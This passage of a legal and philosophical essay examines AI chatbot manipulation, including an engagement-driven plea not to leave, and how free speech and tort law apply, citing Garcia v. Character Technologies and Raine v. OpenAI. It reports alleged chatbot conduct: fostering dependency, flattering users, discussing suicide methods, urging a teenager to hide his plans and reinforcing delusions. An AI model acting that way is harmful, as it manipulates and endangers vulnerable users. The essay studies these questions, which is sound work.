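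Training for engagement could produce the plea in a similar way. A company might test hundreds of replies to a goodbye and automatically keep whichever led to the longest conversations. If a plea did best, it could reach millions of users before anyone at the company had read it. Models also learn from novels and web pages in which people manipulate one another.

If nobody meant to hide anything, Susser and colleagues' definition does not apply. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt, and it is unclear who made one. Sunstein's definition still applies because it depends on how the influence engages the target, not on anyone's intent. Klenk's 2021 definition refers to aims, but his 2024 version replaces human intention with function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designer intended, and a plea that remained in use after testing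 because it prolonged conversations has a similar function.

*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle, covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. This definition does not require intent, so it would cover unplanned flattery. But it could also cover some good advice, such as advice about a recipe, because no user is fully aware of why a chatbot words an answer as it does. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower test, which requires the system to covertly steer the user towards an objective hidden from them.

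Carroll and colleagues identify four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each can apply without human intent, though "intent" then needs a different meaning.

A system has an incentive to influence a user if doing so would increase its reward in training. Suppose a chatbot's reply affects Neil's mood, his mood affects how long he talks the next evening, and the chatbot is rewarded for long conversations. The chatbot then has an incentive to change his mood, whether or not its designers intended this. A system rewarded for months of use has more opportunity to exploit such an incentive than one rewarded for a single reply, because habits take time to form. But an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it.

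Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning about how that behaviour serves some objective. They do not claim that the system has a mind or moral status. Researchers could test for this kind of intent by changing the conditions so that pleading no longer prolonged conversations. If the system then stopped pleading, that would suggest it had been pleading to prolong them. Researchers had not agreed on how to measure intent when Carroll and colleagues wrote, but a definition of manipulation that leaves intent out might include a harmful, covert reply that a system produced once while trying out replies at random, which looks more like an accident.

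Whether influence is covert depends on what the user knows, so it can be covert without anyone having planned it. It is hard to decide what the user has to be unaware of. Neil knows that he is talking to software, but he may not know how the company trained it, and even the engineers may not know why it produced a particular phrase. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, in which case the open plea would again not count as manipulation.

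Harm can also occur without a plan, but identifying it requires comparing how Neil changed with how he would have changed anyway, and then judging that the difference is for the worse. That judgment is straightforward if he loses sleep, but if his politics change, a regulator would have to decide which opinions were better. Incentives and covertness are therefore a more promising basis for a rule about belief shaping, because a regulator could investigate both without judging Neil's beliefs.

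As Carroll and colleagues stress, designers remain responsible for making their systems safe. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, if they pursue some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that wants longer conversations and never checks how its model gets them comes close to this description. The charge of recklessness is stronger now than it would have been when the first flattering model surprised its developers, because researchers have since documented the risks of training for approval.

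### Bad outcomes and bad treatment

Suppose Neil's chatbot plays on his fear of debt to get him onto a cheaper energy tariff, without telling him why it keeps bringing up debt. He switches and saves £200 a year. The outcome is good, but Neil could still object that the company should have just told him about the tariff.

A law might address two separate complaints about manipulation, which *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes as welfarist and Kantian. The welfarist complaint is that manipulation replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about their lives and so are likely to choose worse. The Kantian complaint is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, even when things turn out well. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Susser and colleagues say the deeper injury is to autonomy,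 the capacity to choose for reasons one can endorse as one's own.

Loss of autonomy may not fully explain why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He has arguably supported her autonomy, but it would still have been better to find another way. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that manipulation can even leave a person fully autonomous.

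The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. On that view, mild flattery from a chatbot might be no worse than ordinary politeness. But Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. The case for stricter standards is strongest where one company's model flatters millions of people, some of whom rely on it for advice.

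Compensation is designed for bad outcomes. It usually aims to put claimants where they would have been without the wrong. If the chatbot had manipulated Neil into a tariff that cost him an extra £200, the company could pay him £200. But the cheaper tariff saved him £200, so returning him to his earlier position would make him poorer. A court could not put a figure on his change of politics unless it was willing to decide that his new opinions are worse than his old ones.

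A law could instead award a fixed sum for how the company treated the user, whatever the effect. Neil would then not have to prove that the chatbot changed his vote, which was hard when only two of seven switches were due to it. But suppose a million users receive the same plea to stay and 900,000 of them log off immediately. If the wrong lies in how the company treated them, all one million have the same claim, including those who barely read the message. At £10 each, the company would owe £10 million, of which £9 million would go to users who logged off immediately. Paying only the 100,000 who stayed would reduce the bill to £1 million, but compensation would again depend on the outcome.

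## Why does free speech law restrain the state and not the private persuader?

An American law that awarded Neil a fixed sum for how a chatbot treated him would have to satisfy the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Neil can't use the amendment against the company behind the chatbot, even if it interfered with how he forms his opinions, but the company may be able to use it against a law meant to protect him.

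### The state action rule

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law abridging the freedom of speech, and courts apply the same limit to the rest of government, including the states. Under the state action rule, private parties generally can't violate the amendment.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck. New York law requires the cable company in Manhattan to provide channels on which the public can broadcast for free. The city had a private nonprofit, the Manhattan Neighborhood Network (MNN), run them. MNN suspended two producers after viewers complained about their video, and the producers sued under the First Amendment, arguing that MNN was performing a public function. *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors* (Goldman and Whitney, 2019) explains that the majority held this argument works only for functions that government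 has traditionally and exclusively performed. Giving other people a place to speak is not one of them, since grocery stores put up community noticeboards and comedy clubs hold open mic nights. According to the ABA Journal's *Kavanaugh decision rejects First Amendment claim against public access channel*, the Court added that state regulation of MNN did not make it a state actor either.

Four justices dissented because the city had appointed MNN to do the city's own job. Justice Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that New York could not escape the First Amendment "by contracting out administration of that forum to a private agent" (quoted in Hudson, *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck*).

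Neil's case is weaker than the producers'. No city appointed the company behind his chatbot, so even the dissent's reasoning would not help him. He can also still say and read whatever he likes, while the producers had lost a chance to speak. Whitney points out that the Court said only that opening property to speakers does not "alone" make a company a state actor, so some further fact about a very large technology company might make it one. Even then, Neil would have to explain how the chatbot abridged his speech by persuading him.

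The majority defended the rule as a protection for private freedom. If the First Amendment bound chatbot companies as it binds cities, a user might be able to sue for viewpoint discrimination when a chatbot refused to draft his racist leaflet. Critics reply that the rule protects whoever owns the means of communication. The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* treats the case as an example of the Court putting property interests ahead of speech. Pettit's view of freedom supports a similar complaint, because the rule leaves a company's power over its users unchecked by the Constitution.

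The majority in Halleck noted that MNN might still be liable under state law if it broke the rules for public access channels. The decision therefore denies Neil a constitutional claim but does not prevent a legislature from giving him another kind of claim.

### If a government directs the chatbot

The Halleck majority also accepted that a private company can become a state actor when the government compels it to do something or acts jointly with it. Suppose a federal agency ordered the company that runs Neil's chatbot to stop it from mentioning criticism of the government's immigration policy. The company could object that the agency was dictating what it published. Neil could object too, because American courts recognise a listener's right to receive speech, separate from the right to speak. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) cites Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which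 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm with the post office that they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda.

An informal request from the agency would be harder to challenge. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. But in Murthy v. Missouri, decided the same year, social media users who blamed federal officials for restrictions on their posts lost because they could not connect the platforms' decisions closely enough to official pressure. Neil would have even more trouble, since he may never learn that his chatbot left anything out.

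Now suppose the agency openly ran its own chatbot to argue for the policy. Neil would have a state actor to sue, but American law lets the government promote its own views, as it does in anti-smoking campaigns. As long as he remained free to read the other side, he would struggle to show that the agency had abridged anyone's speech. So even without the state action rule, he would probably have no claim for being persuaded.

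### What the theories say about the listener's mind

The philosophers and lawyers who developed the theory behind free speech law cared a lot about what happens in a listener's mind. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it. They lose the chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is true, or the clearer understanding that comes from seeing why it is false. Mill thought that someone who knew only one side of a case knew little even of that side. This is roughly the position of someone using the tailored chatbot, which leaves out the case against the tax cut. Brown reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Jonathan Seglow, who argues that social media algorithms built to maximise engagement favour sensational material over the wide range of views that Mill wanted people to test.

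Thomas Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) turned this concern into a limit on the reasons a government may give for restricting speech. Under Scanlon's principle, a government may not restrict speech because listeners will come to hold false beliefs. It also may not restrict speech because listeners will do something harmful, if the speech contributes only by convincing them that the act is worth doing. It may punish someone who publishes a simple method for making nerve gas at home, because that supplies the means to do harm, but not someone who merely convinces people that a law deserves to be broken. Scanlon argued that people who regard themselves as autonomous, and so capable of weighing reasons, could not let the state decide which reasons they hear.

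On this principle, Neil's change of party could not justify a restriction, even if his new opinions were mistaken. But if the pleading chatbot keeps him up by making him feel guilty, without convincing him that staying up is worthwhile, his lost sleep doesn't clearly fall under either of Scanlon's prohibitions. Scanlon later found the principle too rigid, partly because it seemed to rule out laws against deceptive advertising. In 1979 he argued instead for weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders, including audiences' interest in good conditions for forming their beliefs and desires. Subliminal advertising harms that interest because it influences people without giving them anything to consider.

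The law professor David Strauss defended a version of the 1972 principle in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991), arguing that the government may not suppress speech out of fear that it will persuade people. Strauss compared such suppression to lying because both are forms of manipulation. A liar tries to control how other people reason so that they will serve the liar's purposes, and a government that hides an argument from its citizens does much the same. The principle protects only persuasion, so it doesn't cover false statements of fact or influence that bypasses a person's reasoning.

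Seana Shiffrin's theory protects speech because people need to speak to others, and to hear what others sincerely think, in order to develop minds of their own. Brown quotes Shiffrin's view that speech helps a person form the distinctive perspective that makes them a separate individual. Lies have a weak claim to protection on this account, because a lie doesn't reveal what the liar thinks. Shiffrin also gives business corporations' speech less weight than that of individual thinkers. A chatbot's flattery seems to have a weak claim on both counts, since a company's software produces it and nobody sincerely holds the opinion it expresses. But if Neil works out what he believes about immigration by arguing with a chatbot, Shiffrin's theory gives him, as a thinker, a strong reason to object when the state interferes.

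These theories suggest an argument for restricting manipulation. Free societies tolerate harmful persuasion because listeners can judge it for themselves. That reason does not apply to influence that bypasses their judgment, and a law against such influence would protect the ability to judge that free speech depends on.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide which influence counts as manipulation, and the theories give strong reasons not to let the state do it. Barthold argues that restrictions on AI speech assume citizens can't be trusted to encounter ideas and make up their own minds, and advises anyone who favours such restrictions to imagine their political enemies enforcing them. If an official from the party Neil left had to decide whether the chatbot converted him properly, even an honest one might notice more manipulation in arguments they disliked. Strauss's comparison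 with lying also strengthens the objection, because a state that suppressed a sound argument by calling it manipulative would itself be manipulating its citizens.

The objection is strong against rules about belief shaping, because an official would have to judge whether the tailored chatbot described the tax cut fairly. It is much weaker against a rule that requires an app to let users leave when they say goodbye, because an official could enforce that without knowing what the conversation was about. Barthold's picture of a citizen who can see and weigh ideas also depends on the citizen being able to see how the influence works. If a company secretly times its messages for Neil's loneliest evenings, he cannot weigh that timing. The theories therefore support some limits on method that officials can apply without judging opinions, but they give little support to a general power to police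 influence.

### How protection shields the company

The First Amendment applies once a legislature passes a law, because passing a law is state action. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that the legal test depends largely on what the law targets. If a law restricts speech because of its topic or message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. They presume the law is unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A law that restricts speech without regard to content generally faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and forbids burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A few categories, including fraud and defamation, have historically fallen outside this protection. Advertising receives less protection than most speech,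 but a chatbot's answer about immigration does not become an advertisement just because the company charges for the service.

Speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), a member of a California water board had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. A federal statute made that lie a crime. Six justices voted to strike the statute down but disagreed on why. Four rejected any general exception for false statements, because it would let the government list subjects on which it would punish falsehoods. They accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or some other material benefit. The other two applied a less demanding test and thought a narrower statute might survive.

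A law that punished every false political statement by a chatbot would therefore probably fail a First Amendment challenge. It also wouldn't apply to the tailored chatbot, which says nothing false. But if a chatbot lied to sell Neil a subscription, Alvarez would not protect the company.

Free speech law also protects companies when they choose and arrange what other people have written. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms remove or demote posts. The majority compared Facebook's main feed to a newspaper's opinion page because Facebook selects and ranks posts by its own standards, which makes the resulting compilation its own expression. Texas wanted a better balance of views, but the majority held that a state may not alter private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".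 On this reasoning, a court could strike down a law that required Neil's chatbot to give both sides of every tax question.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, and Justice Thomas criticised the discussion of feeds as unnecessary to that result. The majority also said that many other interests could justify regulating social media. It distinguished an earlier case that had upheld rules requiring cable companies to carry local broadcasters, because those rules were meant to keep local stations in business, not to balance opinions. By analogy, a law that made it easier for Neil to move his chat history to a competitor would be easier to defend than one that told his chatbot what to say about tax.

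In a footnote, the NetChoice majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' online behavior and apply no content standards. Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked about a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide what is hateful. In that case, perhaps no human would have chosen to exclude a particular view. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* counts four justices who raised this question, which the Court did not answer.

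According to JOLT Digest, a court in the District of Columbia cited the footnote in refusing to dismiss a case against Meta, and a New York judge did so in a case against TikTok. The question also matters to the litigation over California's limits on personalised feeds. But a federal appeals court has treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, and Brown doubts that prediction and expression can be separated. Brown imagines a newspaper editor who tells the staff to print whatever readers find engaging, because people who have worked all day deserve a good time. That editor has made an expressive choice, so a company that ranks posts purely by engagement may have made one too.

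None of this was about a chatbot, which writes its own text. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge declined at an early stage to accept that a chatbot's output was speech. Barthold thinks that is plainly wrong, and argues that companies exercise editorial control when they select training data, set goals for a model's behaviour and build filters. Thayer (2026) replies in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that chatbots deserve much weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users and are not public squares. But American courts protect books read alone at home, which aren't public squares either. How a company controls its chatbot seems more relevant than the size of the audience.

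If protection depends on editorial control, it oddly favours companies that influence people on purpose. A company that deliberately trains its chatbot to favour low taxes makes an editorial choice much like a newspaper's, so it has a strong claim to protection for shaping Neil's beliefs. Its claim is weaker if automated testing for engagement produces a plea that nobody at the company has read. A legislature may therefore find it easiest to regulate influence that nobody planned. Even then, Neil's right to receive the chatbot's answers could protect those answers from some restrictions.

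### When the conversation is a treatment

Chiles v. Salazar, which the Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026, made it harder for a legislature to treat a companion chatbot as something like a therapist and regulate what it says, as governments have long done with professionals who advise clients. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who offered only talk therapy, challenged a Colorado law that banned conversion therapy, treatment meant to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, for people under 18. Howe (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that the lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and applied the most lenient constitutional test. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that they should have applied strict scrutiny, because the law allowed Chiles to express some views to clients and forbade others.

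Colorado argued that it was regulating a medical treatment. Justice Gorsuch replied for the majority that speech does not "become conduct just because it can also be described as a 'treatment'", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*. He distinguished speech from medication, medical devices and physical interventions. The Court returned the case to the lower courts rather than striking the law down itself, but it strongly hinted that the law would fail. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that Colorado was merely holding Chiles to the same standard of care as other professionals and that the ruling could lead to unsafe treatment.

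Relabelling a chatbot's words as a product or a treatment is therefore unlikely to be enough on its own to avoid the First Amendment. But Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a law which restricted a subject without favouring a viewpoint would present "a different and more difficult question". The wording of a rule about goodbyes could therefore matter a great deal. A rule that a companion app must stop sending messages for an hour after the user says goodbye applies whatever the next message would have been, so it has a better chance of facing only intermediate scrutiny than a ban on telling users that they will be lonely, which targets a message. Evidence that chatbots' replies to goodbyes keep people online would help show why the rule is needed.

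Companies have already tried to extend Chiles well beyond therapy. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes how RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, cited Chiles against a New York law on pricing algorithms. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar argument in April against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, but Colorado repealed the provisions in May, before a court ruled on the argument. The RealPage case was still undecided in July, so no court had yet accepted either argument.

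Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting the editorial autonomy of whoever publishes it, so that the First Amendment increasingly works as a veto on regulation. This describes the difficulty with content rules well, but it is less accurate about fraud, competition and content-neutral design rules, which legislatures still have some room to pursue.

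### Europe's different starting point

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. Unlike the First Amendment, it expressly allows restrictions. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of the aims listed in the article, such as protecting health or the rights of others, and be necessary in a democratic society. In practice, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the restriction is proportionate to its aim.

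European human rights law allows a government to cite a medium's persuasive power as a reason for restricting speech. In Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom (2013), a campaign group challenged a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, accepting that broadcasting is particularly influential and that the ban protected public debate from distortion by wealthy groups. An American court would probably have rejected the second reason, since *Moody* repeats the principle that government may not restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others. A European government could argue that a chatbot conversing privately with millions of voters is more influential still, though the small effects of everyday chatbot use would weaken that argument. The narrow vote also suggests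 that a much broader ban would be vulnerable to challenge.

European states may also have a duty to protect people from one another. In Appleby v. United Kingdom (2003), the owner of a shopping centre had stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there. The campaigners lost, as the producers in Halleck did, but the Strasbourg court did not rely on private ownership alone. It also found that they had other ways to reach the public. If the owner's refusal had destroyed the essence of their freedom of expression, the state might have had a duty to step in.

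The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), written for its member governments, applies this idea to AI. It repeats that real freedom of expression can require protective measures "even in the sphere of relations between individuals", and treats sycophancy and personalised persuasion as risks to the freedom to form and hold opinions. It also warns that filters meant to reduce these risks can become censorship. It is still unsettled whether AI-generated text deserves the same protection as human expression. The Council of Europe suggests considering how far a person controlled the output, what design choices the developer made and why, and how closely the output reflects what the user meant to say.

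In Europe, Neil could not sue the company in the Strasbourg court, which hears complaints only against states. He would have to argue that his own government had failed to protect him, normally after trying the national courts first. States have considerable freedom in how they meet this duty, and the Strasbourg court had not ruled on generative AI when the guidance appeared. The guidance separates "permissible persuasion" from "unacceptable manipulation", but a court would still have to decide which category the tailored chatbot falls into. Article 9, which protects freedom of thought, might offer him another argument. Under Article 10, his best prospect is that a national parliament passes a law to protect people in his position and a court finds it proportionate.

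## What happens when an injured user sues a chatbot's maker?

Neil wouldn't need a new law to sue the company, because tort law already lets people sue private parties who have injured them. Since 2024, dozens of users and bereaved families have brought such claims against chatbot companies in the United States, mostly over deaths, self-harm and mental illness. Lawyers pick cases they think they can win, so these lawsuits are a good guide to which harms lawyers expect a court to recognise, but not to which harms are common.

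### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had been using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional characters. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's account in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The case was then at an early stage, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and it ended before a trial could test them.

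Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to her, and he wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. He quit his basketball team, spent more time alone in his bedroom and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to her. The character urged him to, and moments later he killed himself.

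Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim and let the others continue.

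Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed the app. But Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Conway held that, if this was true, Google could be liable for making a component of a defective product and for knowingly helping to distribute it. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this reasoning might make any company that supplies a model liable for whatever other companies build with it. It also means that two firms can't necessarily escape liability to a plaintiff by blaming each other.

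Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, but Conway refused, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court papers did not disclose the terms, and the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) notes that judges still had to approve them. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it. So no court decided whether the app caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's order, which does not bind other judges.

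### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character Technologies relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech. People can't ordinarily assert someone else's rights in court, but Conway allowed the company to do so for its users. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men, who couldn't buy weak beer until 21 although women could at 18. This part of the order helps chatbot companies, because anyone who sues over a chatbot's words may have to contend with the rights of all the users who want to keep reading them. Even Goldman, who thinks the company should have won on free speech, is uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right when the listener was allegedly addicted to what he received.

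The users' right only matters if the output is speech, and Conway wrote that "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that it is. The defendants compared the app to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained how it was similar. She also drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to a language model. She left the question open, contrary to a Courthouse News report that she said language models are not speech, and the company could have raised it again later in the case.

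Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if someone means to convey a message with them. A language model has no intentions of the kind people have, so its words would be nobody's message. The lawyers cited a 1980s case in which an appeals court refused to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to make sounds like human words (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). The company replied that the court had dealt with Blackie in a humorous footnote and had not considered listeners' rights.

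In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argues that a chatbot's output carries the expression of the developers who train the model and the users who steer it. It points out that nobody in the case was claiming rights for the chatbot itself. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives an example from training. A developer may tell human raters to reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change, or to reward answers that deny it. Either way, the model's later answers about the climate reflect a choice people made.

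This argument works well when a developer rewards one view of climate change, but less well for the messages Sewell read on his last evening, which no one at the company had chosen or seen. Rewarding one view of the climate doesn't mean the developer expresses a view in every sentence the model produces. The argument from listeners' rights doesn't have this weakness. EFF maintains that people have a right to receive speech even when the speaker has no right to say it. In *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, Figueroa (2026) argues, following the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, that the first question is whether there is speech, not whether there is a speaker. American courts have protected automated output before. In Search King v. Google (2003), a federal trial court in Oklahoma treated Google's rankings of web pages as protected opinions.

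The companies probably have the better argument on this narrow point. If Neil asks a chatbot to explain a tax, the explanation is as useful to him as the same words in a book, and a government that could freely ban it would have a lot of power over what he learns. But a company can win this point and still be liable, because courts award damages for defamation and fraud even though people commit both by speaking. EFF accepts that governments can regulate chatbots to address the harms they cause, if the rules fit the harm.

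FIRE is more worried about lawsuits, and points to many failed claims against musicians, publishers and game makers. Character Technologies cited suits that had blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. But a song is the same for every listener, while Character.AI composed replies to one boy for ten months. The replies may still be speech, but that difference could affect what precautions a court thinks the company should have taken.

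### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI in California. Their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

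The lawyers attribute this to OpenAI's design choices. They say the company gave its GPT-4o model a lasting memory, human-like expressions of empathy and a stronger tendency to agree with users. According to the complaint, OpenAI originally programmed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 it replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation. Adam's use allegedly rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. OpenAI's records should show whether those dates and numbers are right, but not how the conversations affected him.

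OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, filed in November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still draw someone away from his family between those messages. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make causation harder to prove, but they wouldn't automatically excuse the company if ChatGPT made his condition worse.

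In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of the cases, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes five about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and worsened users' mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). For example, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that it deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

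The group of suits has kept growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private injury suits filed on one day in October, when eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, mostly over its safety claims. By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

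The rulings against OpenAI so far have dealt with procedure and temporary protection, not whether the company is to blame. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. The judge decided only whether the suit overlapped too much with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another case, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a further hearing after his ex-girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. The San Francisco families suing over deaths were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths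 Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on December 1.

### What a claim has to prove

Injured users who sue a chatbot's maker mostly rely on negligence and strict product liability. Negligence means the company owed the user a duty to take care and failed to do so. Strict product liability doesn't require carelessness, but the plaintiff has to show that the company supplied a product and that it was defective. Under either theory, the plaintiff must also prove that the failure or defect caused a recognised injury.

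Garcia's lawyers gave two reasons why the company owed Sewell a duty, and Conway accepted one of them. They argued that the company's control over the app created a special relationship with him. She found no authority for this, since a hospital's duty to a suicidal patient rests on its power to watch and restrain the patient. They also argued that the company had created a foreseeable risk of harm. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates such a risk to others and who can control it, and she held that releasing the app could meet this test. Foreseeability will be harder to prove in some cases. OpenAI is being sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University and argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

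Whether a chatbot is a "product" is a harder question. American courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so one court rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But an app can be defective regardless of the ideas it expresses. Conway cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas expressed in it.

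Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That seems too strong for age checks, which work the same way whatever the characters talk about. The objection is more convincing for the characters' human mannerisms, such as saying "Uhm", which Conway also treated as a design choice, because a stammer in a film script is part of the character. Sycophancy, which the Raines' lawyers blame, is even harder to separate from content. OpenAI couldn't make ChatGPT less agreeable without changing what it tells people, whereas it could shorten ChatGPT's memory without changing the opinions it expresses. Belief shaping falls outside Conway's definition altogether, because the ideas themselves change what people believe. Companies can also now cite *Chiles*, decided ten months after her order, against attempts to avoid the First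 Amendment by relabelling speech.

A plaintiff in California can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury could reasonably apply this second test to a chatbot that remembers a lonely teenager's confessions. Both tests require the plaintiff to prove causation, and courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, so another person's carelessness did not count as its legal cause. Courts make exceptions, such as when the defendant's conduct caused the mental illness that led to the suicide. Chat logs can help prove causation because they may show someone discussing a plan with the chatbot shortly before carrying it out.

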